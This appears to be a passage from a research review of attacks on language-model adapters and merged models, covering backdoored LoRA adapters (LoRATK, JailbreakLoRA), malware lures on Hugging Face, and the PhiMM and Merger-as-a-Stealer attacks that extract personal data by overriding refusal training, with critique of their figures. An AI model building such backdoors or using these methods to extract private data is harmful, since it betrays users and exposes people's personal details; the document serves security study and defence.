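Liu and colleagues released the first version of *LoRATK* in 2024 and published it in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in 2025. They argue that the standard objection is much weaker for adapters than for full models. An adapter is a small download, and popular software lets users swap adapters while the model is running, so users lose little by trying a bad one. No adapter developer has the reputation that Meta has for full models. For some uses there may be no official alternative. Someone who wants a chatbot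 to play a particular fictional character, for example, will probably need an adapter made by another fan.

They support this with counts of the adapters that people had shared on Hugging Face for four popular models by 8 May 2025:

| Base model | Adapters | LoRA adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1,909 | 1,836 (96.2%) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 936 | 896 (95.7%) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 850 | 783 (92.1%) |
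| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 848 | 796 (93.9%) |

The upload counts show that LoRA is the normal format for sharing adapters, but the claim that users are less careful with adapters is based on argument rather than data about users.

Training a separate malicious adapter for each purpose is impractical if people want adapters for thousands of purposes. The LoRATK attacker instead trains a single adapter that contains only the backdoor, downloads useful adapters that other people have made, merges the backdoor into each and uploads the results. The merging requires no further training and no data for the useful tasks.

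The method depends on where the backdoor sits. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. People who train adapters choose which of these matrices to change. When Liu and colleagues deleted the feed-forward changes from a backdoor adapter, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%. The other deletions they tried left it at 100%. They therefore train the backdoor in the feed-forward part alone. If the useful adapter changes only the attention part, the merged model has:

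attention: W_att + Δ_task
feed-forward: W_ff + Δ_backdoor

The backdoor and the useful adapter change different matrices, so they don't interfere directly. This can't fully explain the results, because the method also worked on useful adapters that change both parts. With those adapters, the backdoor succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 61.5% for a backdoor spread over all the matrices. Concentrating the backdoor seems to help it survive even where the changes overlap.

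Liu and colleagues tested three backdoors, which made the model comply with harmful requests, insult the user or refuse to help. The existing training data for insults and refusals used the same reply every time, and backdoors trained on it mostly disappeared in a plain merge, with success rates of 0.6% and 7.2%. When another language model reworded the replies in many ways before training, the rates rose to 27.6% and 41.5%. Varied replies aren't essential, since Merge Hijacking and RogueMerge use fixed outputs, but both include extra steps to make the backdoor survive merging.

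Combining a feed-forward backdoor with a useful adapter that changes only two of the four attention matrices produces a layout that typically fewer than ten benign adapters use, so a hub could reject such uploads. Liu and colleagues therefore made a second version that fills in the missing matrices from another backdoor adapter, which gives the result one of the most common layouts.

They tested both versions on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3. The ten tasks were eight sets of commonsense questions, a set of medical exam questions (MedQA) and a set of short programming problems (MBPP). Before merging, the backdoor-only adapters worked almost every time. The scores (%) after merging, averaged over several adapter layouts and the three backdoors, were:

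| Base model and task | Useful adapter alone | Feed-forward version: task | Feed-forward version: backdoor | Common-layout version: task | Common-layout version: backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, commonsense | 87.5 | 84.8 | 95.8 | 84.7 | 95.8 |
| Llama, medical | 65.0 | 62.7 | 98.0 | 62.5 | 98.1 |
| Llama, programming | 43.7 | 34.9 | 99.6 | 34.0 | 99.6 |
| Mistral, commonsense | 86.2 | 84.4 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 72.6 |
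| Mistral, medical | 60.0 | 53.3 | 98.7 | 57.5 | 99.4 |
| Mistral, programming | 34.3 | 19.7 | 98.5 | 26.3 | 99.4 |

The malicious adapter is well disguised on the commonsense tasks, where a user who tried it would still see a gain of about 14 points over the 70.4% that Llama scored without any adapter. Most of the small loss relative to a clean adapter comes from one uncommon layout, on which the feed-forward version scored 75.9%. That version averaged 87.1% on the other four layouts, practically the same as a clean adapter.

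On programming, by contrast, the Llama adapters lost about a fifth of their score and the Mistral adapters lost between 23% and 43%, depending on the version. Someone comparing programming adapters by score would probably choose another one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be sensitive to the model family, especially on specialised tasks.

The method's main advantage is that it takes little work. Training an adapter on the useful task and the backdoor together gave better results on commonsense tasks with Llama (87.4% on the task and 99.7% for the backdoor), but the attacker would have to repeat the work for every task. Training a finished adapter further on the backdoor data cut its commonsense score to 41.3% on Llama, although the score stayed at 85.5% on Mistral.

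In this scenario, the victim loads the finished adapter directly onto the base model. Merging it with other components instead would multiply it by another coefficient, and the backdoor could fade as ordinary backdoors did in the *BadMerging* experiments. LoRATK therefore explains why someone would download a malicious component better than it explains whether the backdoor would survive their merge.

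### JailbreakLoRA: training for both goals at once

In *JailbreakLoRA*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2026) also criticize earlier attacks for focusing on the attack success rate and neglecting the reason people install adapters, which is to improve performance on some task. Unlike the LoRATK attacker, theirs trains the adapter on several useful tasks and the attack together. These goals have little to do with each other, so progress on one can undo progress on another.

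They use two remedies. One is uncertainty weighting, which sets the importance of each goal automatically. In its usual form, training minimises:

Σ [ Lᵢ / (2σᵢ²) + log σᵢ ]

Lᵢ is the loss on goal i, and σᵢ is a number that training adjusts along with the weights. A large σᵢ reduces the influence of a goal whose loss is noisy or stays high. The term log σᵢ keeps training from making every σᵢ so large that no goal has much influence.

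The other remedy deals with conflicting gradients. Suppose the useful task's gradient would change two weights by (1, 0) and the attack's would change them by (−1, 1). The sum is (0, 1), which makes no progress on the useful task. A common solution removes from each change the part that opposes the other. The attack's change becomes (0, 1), the task's becomes (0.5, 0.5), and their sum, (0.5, 1.5), makes progress on both.

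When the trigger appears, the adapter also makes the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request. Language models tend to continue as they began, so this makes a harmful answer more likely.

Wei and colleagues report a 16.0% improvement in attack success over the best earlier adapter attacks and a 16.5% average improvement on the useful tasks. Both figures compare one malicious adapter with another. A comparison with the best clean adapters for the same tasks, which users could download instead, would better show how attractive the adapter would be on a hub.

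Other attacks also rely on the component's usefulness. The component in RogueMerge raised the merged model's scores, and PhiMM, a 2025 attack that extracts personal data, disguises its component as a specialist model.

### Lures in real attacks

The known attacks on Hugging Face users in 2026 mostly hid malware in files or code rather than harmful behaviour in weights. The lures used in these attacks would work just as well for a poisoned component.

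In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI model topped Hugging Face's list of trending repositories. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a file that installed malware. HiddenLayer considers the numbers almost certainly fake because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. Some of the same accounts followed another user with six malicious repositories, one of which had "Merged" in its name.

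This case counts against using popularity as a sign of safety. It is also poor evidence of how many people a lure attracts, because nobody can separate the real downloads from the fake ones.

Two smaller campaigns offered "uncensored" models, which large developers avoid releasing. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. ThreatRoundup notes in *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) that all five were advertised as "uncensored". A tested model from an established company isn't a substitute for users who want one that refuses nothing.

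Not everyone who downloaded these models was a victim. Two of the models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, and their owner added the part that activates the malware only on 26 November, a day before Düzgün published the scan. Most people who had downloaded them by then had received an inactive version. Jiang and colleagues found the same delaying tactic on NPM. The five models also do not represent all the malicious material on the hub, because Düzgün was looking for tricks in one file format and such a scan would not detect a backdoor in the weights.

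Attackers can attract downloads without offering a working model. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that fake copies of Alibaba's Qwen2 mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, and that one of the most popular copies contained no neural network.

### How far unsafe models spread

The best measurements of adoption come from *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, published by Nguyen, Le and Babar in October 2026. They searched other people's work for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged. Of these, 3,757 (22.1%) appeared in at least one public GitHub repository, with 21,313 references across 5,040 repositories. On Hugging Face, 1,239 public web applications also referred to flagged models.

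Flagged models had spread less through fine-tuning. Only 136 (0.8%) had served as the starting point for another model. Those 136 had 419 descendants, which had been downloaded 22,963 times in total, and the database had also flagged 43 of the descendants. Of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent, only 57 had a flagged parent. Most of the problems therefore seem to have started with the flagged model or its file format, although these counts miss any undeclared or unscanned parents.

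A small classifier that detects sentiment in text had more than 655,000 downloads, despite a warning that opening its file could run harmful code. Developers had fine-tuned it into 24 other models, and only four of those had switched to the safer safetensors format.

The code references counted in these figures don't prove that anyone runs the models, and the most frequently referenced model is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated software tests. Some developers may have added a model before the warning appeared. More importantly, "vulnerable" here mostly means that a file could run unsafe code. In a closer check of 289 flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues found no backdoor threats, and their study excludes poisoned training data. The study does show that developers build on components that carry public warnings, which makes it more plausible that they would also build on a poisoned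 component with no warning, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

### Whether people would choose a malicious component

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers may prioritize performance or convenience over security, or may not know about the risk, and leave the question to future surveys. Evidence from other studies is mixed. The engineers interviewed for *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) commonly picked models from large companies, which supports the standard objection. Users of image generators seem less cautious. According to *Customization under Fire* (2026), they usually choose adapters by preview pictures, titles and community ratings, and have no practical way to check whether an adapter is safe. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) notes that a single image adapter with a powerful or unusual style can attract hundreds of thousands of downloads. However,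 users can see what an image adapter offers at a glance, which isn't possible with a language adapter.

No published experiment appears to have measured whether people choose malicious components over clean ones. Liu and colleagues leave downloading out of their tests because it is "entirely user-driven and outside the attacker's control", and measure only the adapter's abilities. High task scores give users a reason to download a component, which an attacker can exploit, but they don't measure how many users would do so. A direct test would show people adapters with different scores, publishers and download counts, and record which ones they merged.

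Automated merging may not need such a test, because it selects components by score. Ilharco and colleagues' search of public checkpoints would have selected a malicious component if it had the top score, regardless of who uploaded it.

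## Extracting personal data through a merged model, 2025

The attacks described so far make the merged model misbehave. In February 2025, two research groups released attacks that instead aim to extract the private data the victim used to train their own model. The attacker has neither that data nor the victim's model. They supply one component, wait for someone to merge it with the victim's model, and then query the merged model.

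### How one component exposes another's data

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its internal emails. The training makes the model more likely to produce the text of those emails, and the model can memorise some of it, including names and phone numbers. To extract these details, someone has to prompt the model in a way that brings them up, and the model may have learned to refuse.

The malicious component adds the missing half, a habit of answering requests for personal details:

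θ_merged = θ_base + λ_vic τ_vic + λ_adv τ_adv

The victim's task vector, τ_vic, contains the memorized personal data, and the attacker's, τ_adv, contains the learned behavior of revealing it. In a backdoor attack, the other components only interfere with the attack, but here one of them is the target. A larger λ_adv normally helps a backdoor, but in a merge where the coefficients add up to 1, it also means a smaller λ_vic, which weakens the merged model's memory of the data the attacker wants.

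The attack is useful only if the victim's model is private and the attacker can query the merged one. If the victim had published their model on a hub, the attacker could download it and query it directly, or merge it with the malicious component locally. Publishing the merged weights would expose the victim's model nearly as much. If the merge is a plain weighted sum of two components, an attacker who knows the recipe can recover the victim's task vector by subtracting the base model and λ_adv τ_adv.

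### PhiMM: training a component to ask for secrets

*Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, Findings of ACL, 2025) introduces an attack called PhiMM, short for "phishing model merging". The victim has a model fine-tuned on private text and wants to add a skill such as mathematics. They download a component from a hub, merge it into their model and put the result online as a chatbot. The attacker sees only the chatbot's written answers.

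To build the component, the attacker needs some text of the same kind as the victim's. The attacker first fine-tunes a model on this text so that it memorises part of it. Then they turn the text into questions and answers. For PII extraction, each question is a passage with a personal detail blanked out, and the answer is the missing detail. For membership inference, the question is a complete passage and the answer is whether the passage was in the training data. The training objective is the usual one:

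minimise over θ: −(1/n) Σ log P_θ(Aᵢ | Qᵢ)

Here Qᵢ is a question, Aᵢ is its answer, and P_θ is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. Because the component has already memorised many of these passages, it should learn to retrieve the answer from its weights. After the merge, the same behaviour is supposed to work on the passages that the victim's model memorised.

Guo and colleagues add a step they call recollection, in which the component writes out the whole passage with the blank filled in before it gives the missing detail. This probably helps because a language model memorises text in order, and writing out the passage repeats the same sequence of tokens. In the membership version, the component repeats the passage and states whether it was in the training data, then gives its formal answer.

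Recollection modestly raised the average success rate of extraction, from 13.4% to 14.9%. It raised the average AUC for membership from 60.1% to 66.1%, but made the results worse for one of the four models on two of the three datasets.

### The disguise

A component that only restores blanked-out text would attract nobody, so the attacker also trains it as a maths, medical or coding model. Training on the new skill alone could make the component forget the attack. PhiMM therefore trains on both at once:

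L = α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_skill

The attacker chooses α, between 0 and 1. A higher value favours the attack and a lower one favours the disguise.

Forgetting was a real problem only for membership inference. When Guo and colleagues varied α over its whole range, the extraction rate stayed between about 26% and 28%, while the membership AUC ranged from about 50% to 75%. The choice of disguise also affected membership inference more than extraction. On Enron, a collection of company emails, the extraction rate for each model was nearly identical whether the component was disguised as a maths, coding or medical model, but membership results varied by up to ten points.

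The disguise was good. These are the averages (%) for the extraction version of the attack, with the scores of an honest specialist for comparison:

| Base model | Component merged with the victim's model | Maths | Coding | Medicine | PII extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Honest specialist | 50.3 | 43.1 | 49.0 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Disguised PhiMM | 44.8 | 44.7 | 48.3 | 15.4 |
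| Gemma 2 2B | Honest specialist | 41.8 | 29.1 | 39.6 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Disguised PhiMM | 43.2 | 28.3 | 40.1 | 18.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Honest specialist | 53.5 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 2.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Disguised PhiMM | 47.1 | 48.4 | 52.6 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Honest specialist | 54.5 | 49.2 | 45.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Disguised PhiMM | 57.6 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 13.2 |

The honest specialist is the right comparison for someone choosing between components. The victim's model before merging is a poor baseline because the Llama version scored only 4.1% on maths and 2.5% on medicine, far below the roughly 20% expected from guessing among five options. Fine-tuning on private text had presumably damaged its ability to answer in the required form.

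A careful user might still notice weaker performance in a few cases. With a Llama model trained on court cases, the maths score was 33.2% after merging the disguised component and 52.6% after merging the benign one. The disguise barely reduced the share of details the attacker extracted, since the undisguised component averaged between 12.1% and 18.9% on the same four models.

### How much more PhiMM extracted

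The four models are small, with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned them on three datasets containing personal details: Enron, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and AI4Privacy, a collection of short texts with labelled personal information. Each merge combined two components with equal weight.

On Enron with Llama, PhiMM's question recovered 3.3% of the missing details from the victim's own model and 27.4% from the merged one. But the victim's model had not been taught to handle that question, and simpler attacks worked better on it. A prefix attack, in which the attacker types the text that comes before the missing detail and lets the model continue, recovered 17.4% before the merge. That fell to 10.9% afterwards, probably because the merge had diluted what the victim's model had memorised.

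An attacker who always used the best available method would thus have gone from 174 details per 1,000 to 274. That is still a serious increase, but it is a rise of about 60%, not the eightfold rise that PhiMM's question alone suggests. The same comparison (%) for all the models and datasets is:

| Dataset | Attack | Llama | Gemma | Phi | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Best before merging | 17.4 | 20.3 | 11.0 | 12.2 |
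| Enron | PhiMM after merging | 27.4 | 32.0 | 20.3 | 23.4 |
| Court judgments | Best before merging | 10.6 | 15.3 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Court judgments | PhiMM after merging | 14.9 | 17.1 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| AI4Privacy | Best before merging | 3.1 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| AI4Privacy | PhiMM after merging | 5.0 | 7.6 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The gain is around ten points on Enron, between two and four on the court judgments and at most two on AI4Privacy. Over all twelve cases, the best attack averaged 10.1% before merging and 15.0% after, a gain of 4.9 points. If PhiMM's own question were the baseline, the gain would be 12.7 points. The abstract reports an average increase of 3.9%, which is a little below 4.9 and far below 12.7.

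The attack also weakens quickly as the victim adds other components. With honest maths, coding and medical models in the merge, the extraction rates (%) on Enron were:

| Components | Llama | Gemma | Phi | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.4 | 32.0 | 20.3 | 23.4 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 22.2 | 12.7 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 11.4 | 15.1 | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 8.0 |

When the merged models had four components, PhiMM recovered less data from each of them than a prefix attack had recovered from the victim's model alone. Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution of the attacker's task vector. If all the components have equal weight, the victim's vector shrinks as well, so the merged model may retain less of both the attacker's trained behavior and the victim's memorized data.

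Among the merging methods tested, TIES leaked the most personal data, probably because it dilutes large changes very little. In a comparison of Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, larger models also leaked more.

### Memory or a good guess?

A correct answer doesn't prove that the merged model memorized anything. In one example from Guo and colleagues, taken from a court judgment, the merged model restored a date, 2 February 2000, and the nationality of the forces that captured Alkhan-Kala, a town in Chechnya. A model could guess "Russian" without having memorized the judgment, but the exact date would be hard to guess.

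*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) examines this problem for language models in general, across 32 languages. When its tests controlled for cues in the prompt that overlap with the answer, models reconstructed far fewer personal details. It concludes that such cues explain earlier reports of leakage better than memorisation does. PhiMM's questions include the whole passage as context, except for the missing detail.

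The kinds of detail that PhiMM recovered best are also consistent with guessing. It recovered locations most easily from Enron and the court judgments, and gender most easily from AI4Privacy. Guo and colleagues note that these have short answers and few possibilities.

The attacker's training data makes guessing even easier. In the experiments, the attacker and the victim each received half of the same dataset, so the malicious component was trained on thousands of emails from the same company and could have learned which cities and people tend to appear in them.

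The 27.4% is an upper limit on what came from the victim's private text, because Guo and colleagues did not test how many answers the merged model could get right without it. They could have largely settled this by merging the malicious component with a model that never saw the victim's half of the data and asking the same questions. Any correct answers would then have come from guesswork or knowledge from elsewhere.

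Their baselines may also understate what an attacker can get without any merge. *R.R* (2025), released in the same month, describes a similar recollection method that needs no malicious component. The attacker asks the victim's model to rewrite a passage with the blanks filled in, repeats this to collect candidates, and ranks them. The paper reports accuracy below 10% for earlier methods, including prefix continuation, and presents its own as an improvement. Nobody appears to have compared R.R with PhiMM on the same model.

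### PhiMM's membership test

For membership inference, Guo and colleagues used news articles from XSum and AG News and Wikipedia text from WikiText. The AUCs (%) for PhiMM's written question, before and after merging, were:

| Base model | XSum | AG News | WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50.1 → 74.4 | 50.1 → 75.4 | 50.0 → 79.6 |
| Gemma | 51.5 → 72.0 | 50.2 → 71.6 | 50.0 → 76.5 |
| Phi | 50.2 → 61.8 | 50.1 → 63.4 | 50.3 → 61.2 |
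| Qwen | 39.8 → 59.1 | 60.1 → 55.8 | 49.7 → 58.3 |

The model answers only yes or no, so the AUC is the average of the share of training texts it correctly accepts and the share of other texts it correctly rejects. The merged model clearly contained some information about its training data on Llama and Gemma, but on Qwen the AUC was not far above chance.

The average rose from 50.2% to 67.4%, close to the 17.4% increase that the abstract reports. Two details make the average look slightly better than it should. In four of the twelve cases, the figure comes from a version without recollection, which scored higher. The unmerged models also often failed to answer in the required form. Qwen failed on 3,980 of roughly 4,000 XSum texts, so its 39.8% is based on only a few answers.

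An attacker who can see the probabilities that a model gives to each token doesn't need PhiMM to test whether the model was trained on a particular text. One standard method compares the probabilities from the victim's model with those from a reference model that wasn't trained on the text, since a model usually gives higher probabilities to its own training text. Another compares the victim's model's probabilities for the text with those for slightly altered copies. Both methods had AUCs of about 75% on the victim's model, and merging in the malicious component barely changed them.

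PhiMM's contribution is therefore narrower than the 17-point rise suggests. On two of the four models, it lets someone who can only read a chatbot's answers do about as well as someone with access to its probabilities. This comparison does not establish how much harm a membership test of this quality can do.

### Merger-as-a-Stealer: undoing a refusal

*Merger-as-a-Stealer* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at EMNLP in November 2025, attacks models that have been trained to withhold private information, unlike the models PhiMM attacked.

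The attacker here is a participant in a joint merge rather than a stranger on a hub. Several parties send their models to a trusted third party, which merges them and gives everyone access to the result through an interface. None of the participants receives the merged weights, so the attacker can't use the subtraction described above. The attacker wants one particular detail about a person, such as an email address. They know the base model and the person's name, and believe that the victim participant's training data includes that person.

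The victim's model is the result of two rounds of training:

θ_vic = θ_base + Δ_expert + Δ_align

The first change, Δ_expert, comes from the victim's specialist data, which contains the private details. The second, Δ_align, comes from safety training that teaches the model to refuse requests for those details. Lu and colleagues tried two common forms of this training. DPO trains the model to favour a refusal over a revealing answer to the same question, while KTO trains it on single answers labelled good or bad.

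Both make the model unlikely to start a sentence that would reveal the memorised detail, but neither is designed to delete it. The attacker can change how likely the model is to start such a sentence.

The attacker first fine-tunes a component on questions about people's personal details. Each training answer starts by agreeing and stops just before the detail, so the attacker needs no real private data. After the merge, the attacker asks directly for a person's detail. As with JailbreakLoRA, the malicious component makes the merged model start with an agreeing phrase. The most likely continuation is then the detail that the victim's model memorised.

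A simplified example shows why the coefficients matter. Suppose the merged model refuses whenever a score is above zero. The victim's safety training adds 1 to the score at full strength, and the malicious component subtracts 6.

- With coefficients of 0.95 for the victim and 0.05 for the attacker, the score is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, and the model refuses.
- With 0.8 and 0.2, the score is 0.80 − 1.20 = −0.40. The model answers, and 80% of the victim's changes are still there to answer from.
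- With 0.5 and 0.5, it answers readily, but half of the victim's changes are gone and it may invent the detail.

Lu and colleagues found that the merged models refused when the attacker's coefficient was below about 0.05 and made things up when it was above about 0.4.

### What Lu and colleagues recovered

The main experiments used five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 200 people at a time. One set of people came from Enron, with their email addresses. The other came from LeakPII, a dataset of 1,000 invented people that Lu and colleagues generated for the purpose. With an attacker's coefficient of 0.2 and task arithmetic, the share of email addresses (%) that the merged model reproduced exactly was:

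| Victim's model | Enron, DPO | Enron, KTO | LeakPII, DPO | LeakPII, KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 75.5 | 69.0 | 20.5 | 39.5 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 76.0 | 46.0 | 36.5 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 76.0 | 41.5 | 32.5 | 30.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75.5 | 54.0 | 12.5 | 44.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 76.0 | 70.0 | 88.5 | 68.0 |

Before merging, no model revealed more than 3.5% of the addresses, and most revealed none.

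With DPO, five models all reached 75.5% or 76% on the Enron data, which suggests that something in the dataset or the scoring made the remaining quarter impossible to get right. Real companies often base email addresses on people's names, so some of the correct answers could be guesses.

Guessing can't explain the LeakPII results. The people are fictional, so the base models' training data cannot have included them, and their email addresses contain several random digits. Lu and colleagues also tested street addresses, phone numbers, US social security numbers and Bitcoin addresses, which are long random strings. With Llama 2 13B as the victim, the merged model reproduced 74% of the Bitcoin addresses exactly. These results are much firmer evidence than PhiMM's that a merged model can disclose what one of its components memorised.

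The balance between habit and memory shows in the results for Qwen 1.5 14B (%):

| Attacker's coefficient | Street address | Email | Social security number | Phone | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 47.5 | 35.0 | 35.5 | 17.0 | 33.5 |
| 0.25 | 65.0 | 53.5 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 16.5 |
| 0.30 | 55.0 | 36.0 | 35.0 | 8.5 | 2.0 |

As the victim's share of the merge shrank, recovery of Bitcoin addresses dropped off first, probably because one wrong character spoils a long random string. Lu and colleagues say the attack works best on details with a regular format, such as emails and street addresses. The Llama 2 results don't fit this pattern, since the attack recovered 74% of the Bitcoin addresses from the merged model but only 17% of the emails.

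Adding the unmodified base model as a third component weakened the attack but didn't stop it. With coefficients of 0.15 for the attacker and 0.7 for the victim, the Qwen merge still reproduced 49.5% of the street addresses and 36% of the emails, but none of the Bitcoin addresses. Lu and colleagues didn't test larger merges.

The attacker doesn't need the target's name when preparing the component. When Lu and colleagues trained it on questions about 200 other invented people, the extraction rate from Llama 2 fell from 73.5% to 70.5% for street addresses and from 61.5% to 52.5% for phone numbers, but rose from 17% to 36% for emails. The component seems to make the model more likely to answer questions in general.

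### Why these rates are probably too high

Lu and colleagues trained the victim's model on direct questions about each person, with the private detail as the answer, until it had memorised them. The attacker then trained on questions with the same wording. In ordinary fine-tuning data, a phone number might appear once at the bottom of an email, and a model may not memorise it or connect it with a question about its owner. The 74% therefore measures how much a merge can release once a model has learned a detail thoroughly, not how often models learn details that well.

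Lu and colleagues compare the attacked merge with the victim's model before merging, not with a harmless merge, so it is also unknown how much of the leakage the malicious component causes. Hammoud and colleagues' work on accidental loss of safety would suggest that merging with any component that lacks the refusal training dilutes the refusals, so some of the leakage might happen with a harmless partner too.

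The disguise is also less convincing than PhiMM's. In a more realistic test, the attacker started from public models for following instructions, mathematics and coding and gave them the same harmful training. With a merging coefficient of 0.4, the merged models revealed between 24% and 65% of the emails. Lu and colleagues write that the third party could not detect the attack by testing the merged model's skills. This is plausible for the coding component, as the score on one programming test fell only from 23.8% to 20.1%. But the maths component's score on school-level problems fell from 64.2% to about 45%, and the instruction-following component's programming score fell from 36.6% to about 6%. Merging alone may have caused part of the decline, so a comparison with an honest version of each component would have been useful.

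### What each attack requires

The two attacks ask for different things from the attacker:

| | PhiMM | Merger-as-a-Stealer |
|---|---|---|
| How the component gets in | The victim downloads it from a hub | The attacker takes part in a joint merge |
| Private text for training | Text like the victim's | None |
| Knowledge when asking | The passage around the missing detail, or the full text for membership | The person's name |
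| Access to the merged model | Written answers | Written answers |
| Merges tested | 2 to 5 components | 2 or 3 components |

PhiMM's first two requirements are harder to meet than the rest. Someone who already has most of a confidential email may have little use for the one missing name. Guo and colleagues list the need for partial private data as a limitation and suggest that synthetic text might replace that data, but they did not test this. The attacker also has to choose between extraction and membership inference, because PhiMM trains a separate component for each.

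Merger-as-a-Stealer requires much less of the attacker. Lu and colleagues write that the attacker needs no "additional knowledge", which is nearly right, although the attacker must still get a component into the merge and name someone whose details the victim's model has memorised. The method doesn't depend on a third party. The attacker could upload a component with the same behaviour to a hub, as in PhiMM, and then question whatever chatbot it was merged into.

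An attacker who uses a hub must first find that chatbot. Guo and colleagues suggest checking the lineage that Hugging Face displays for merged models. For private services, they train the component to include an unusual marker in its answers. On the Enron dataset, the victim's Llama model produced the marker 128 times before the merge and 14,186 times after it. The marker is an imperfect sign of a merge, since the unmerged Phi model produced it 4,642 times, probably because the question mentions it.

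*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Abu-Ghazaleh and Alouani, 2026) shows that an attacker can also cause leaks without merging. By adding examples to the victim's training data, the attacker can make a model memorise and leak a separate record that the attacker has never seen. The poisoned examples make the wrong completions near the record less likely, so the model settles on the true one. Extraction succeeded up to 100% of the time on language models. Anyone worried about leaks from merging therefore also has to consider where the training data came from.

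### Defences

Neither group tested a defence in the versions released in February 2025, and the published PhiMM paper doesn't test one either. Guo and colleagues suggest finding and pruning the part of the weights that responds to the attacker's questions. Lu and colleagues call for better safety training and stronger defences in general.

More refusal training for the victim's model is unlikely to be enough, because a merge can undo it without erasing the private details the model has memorized. Repeating the training after the merge might restore the refusals, but those details would still be in the weights, where another attack could reach them. Removing personal details from the data before fine-tuning takes away what the attacker wants, whatever the model is later merged with. Where that isn't possible, the owner could add a few invented people to the training data, as Lu and colleagues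 did on a larger scale, and ask the merged model for their details before putting it online.

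## Membership inference and differential privacy in merged models, 2025 to 2026

Even when no component is malicious, a merged model can reveal whose records were in the training data. Averaging shrinks each component's contribution, which should make the data it memorised harder to detect. But the merged weights still depend on every component's data, and few researchers have measured how much of this dependence an outsider can detect.

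### What averaging does to memorised records

The most direct measurement predates the privacy attacks on merging. Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on three sets of 3,000 news articles and averaged the three resulting models. The sets had 1,000 articles in common. For each article x, they compared the probability of the text under the unmodified GPT-2 with its probability under the model they were testing:

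ratio(x) = p_base(x) / p_model(x)

A ratio well below 1 is a sign that the model has memorised the article. The average ratios were:

| Model | Articles in one component's data | Articles in all three |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One component, on its own articles | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Average of the three components | 0.65–0.66 | 0.24 |
| One model trained on all the articles | 0.32 | 0.32 |

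Averaging the models reduced memorization of articles that only one component had seen, but hardly affected memorization of articles that the components shared. If three hospitals averaged their models, a patient with the same records at all three would gain almost no privacy.

Comparing the ratio of 0.66 with 1.00 also overstates how well the unshared articles were hidden. The merged model predicts new articles worse than GPT-2 does, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 30.63 against 23.50, so the right benchmark is a ratio of about 1.3. The merged model's perplexity on new articles was therefore still about twice its perplexity on articles from one component's data. For a component alone, the factor was almost seven.

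Zaman and colleagues tested only plain averaging and reported average ratios rather than an AUC. Their components were also badly overfitted, since each predicted new articles worse than unmodified GPT-2 did.

Later results are mixed. When Guo and colleagues merged their PhiMM component into a victim's model, tests based on token probabilities worked almost as well as before. In *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), a competition entry on making a language model forget chosen records, merging seemed to remove the signal completely. One component had forgotten too little, with an AUC of 81.8%, and the other too much, with an AUC of 2.2%. The low score also reveals membership, because an attacker can reverse the test. The merged model scored 50.1%. But ordinary components have no reason to err in opposite directions as these did, and the result on the organisers' hidden data was less favourable.

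Multitask learning, in which one network learns several tasks together, offers closely related evidence. Abascal, Berrios and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning*, attacked the part of the network that all the tasks share. A task could be one person's photos or one topic on a question-and-answer site. Their attack uses dependence among the embeddings of samples from one task to decide whether the whole task was in the training data. It worked even with samples the network had never seen, although it worked considerably better with the actual training records. A merged model might leak less than a jointly trained one, but the results give reason to doubt that shared weights contain only general knowledge.

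### The dispute over membership inference

Researchers disagree about whether a successful membership test is much of a threat. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, examined 13 influential attacks on classifiers, covering 61 pairs of attack and dataset. They set five conditions for a genuine threat:

| Condition | Requirement | Result |
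|---|---|---|
| Sensitive disclosure | The data cover a whole population, the secret facts are unique to each matching record, and the attacker's prior knowledge is plausible | No dataset covered a whole population |
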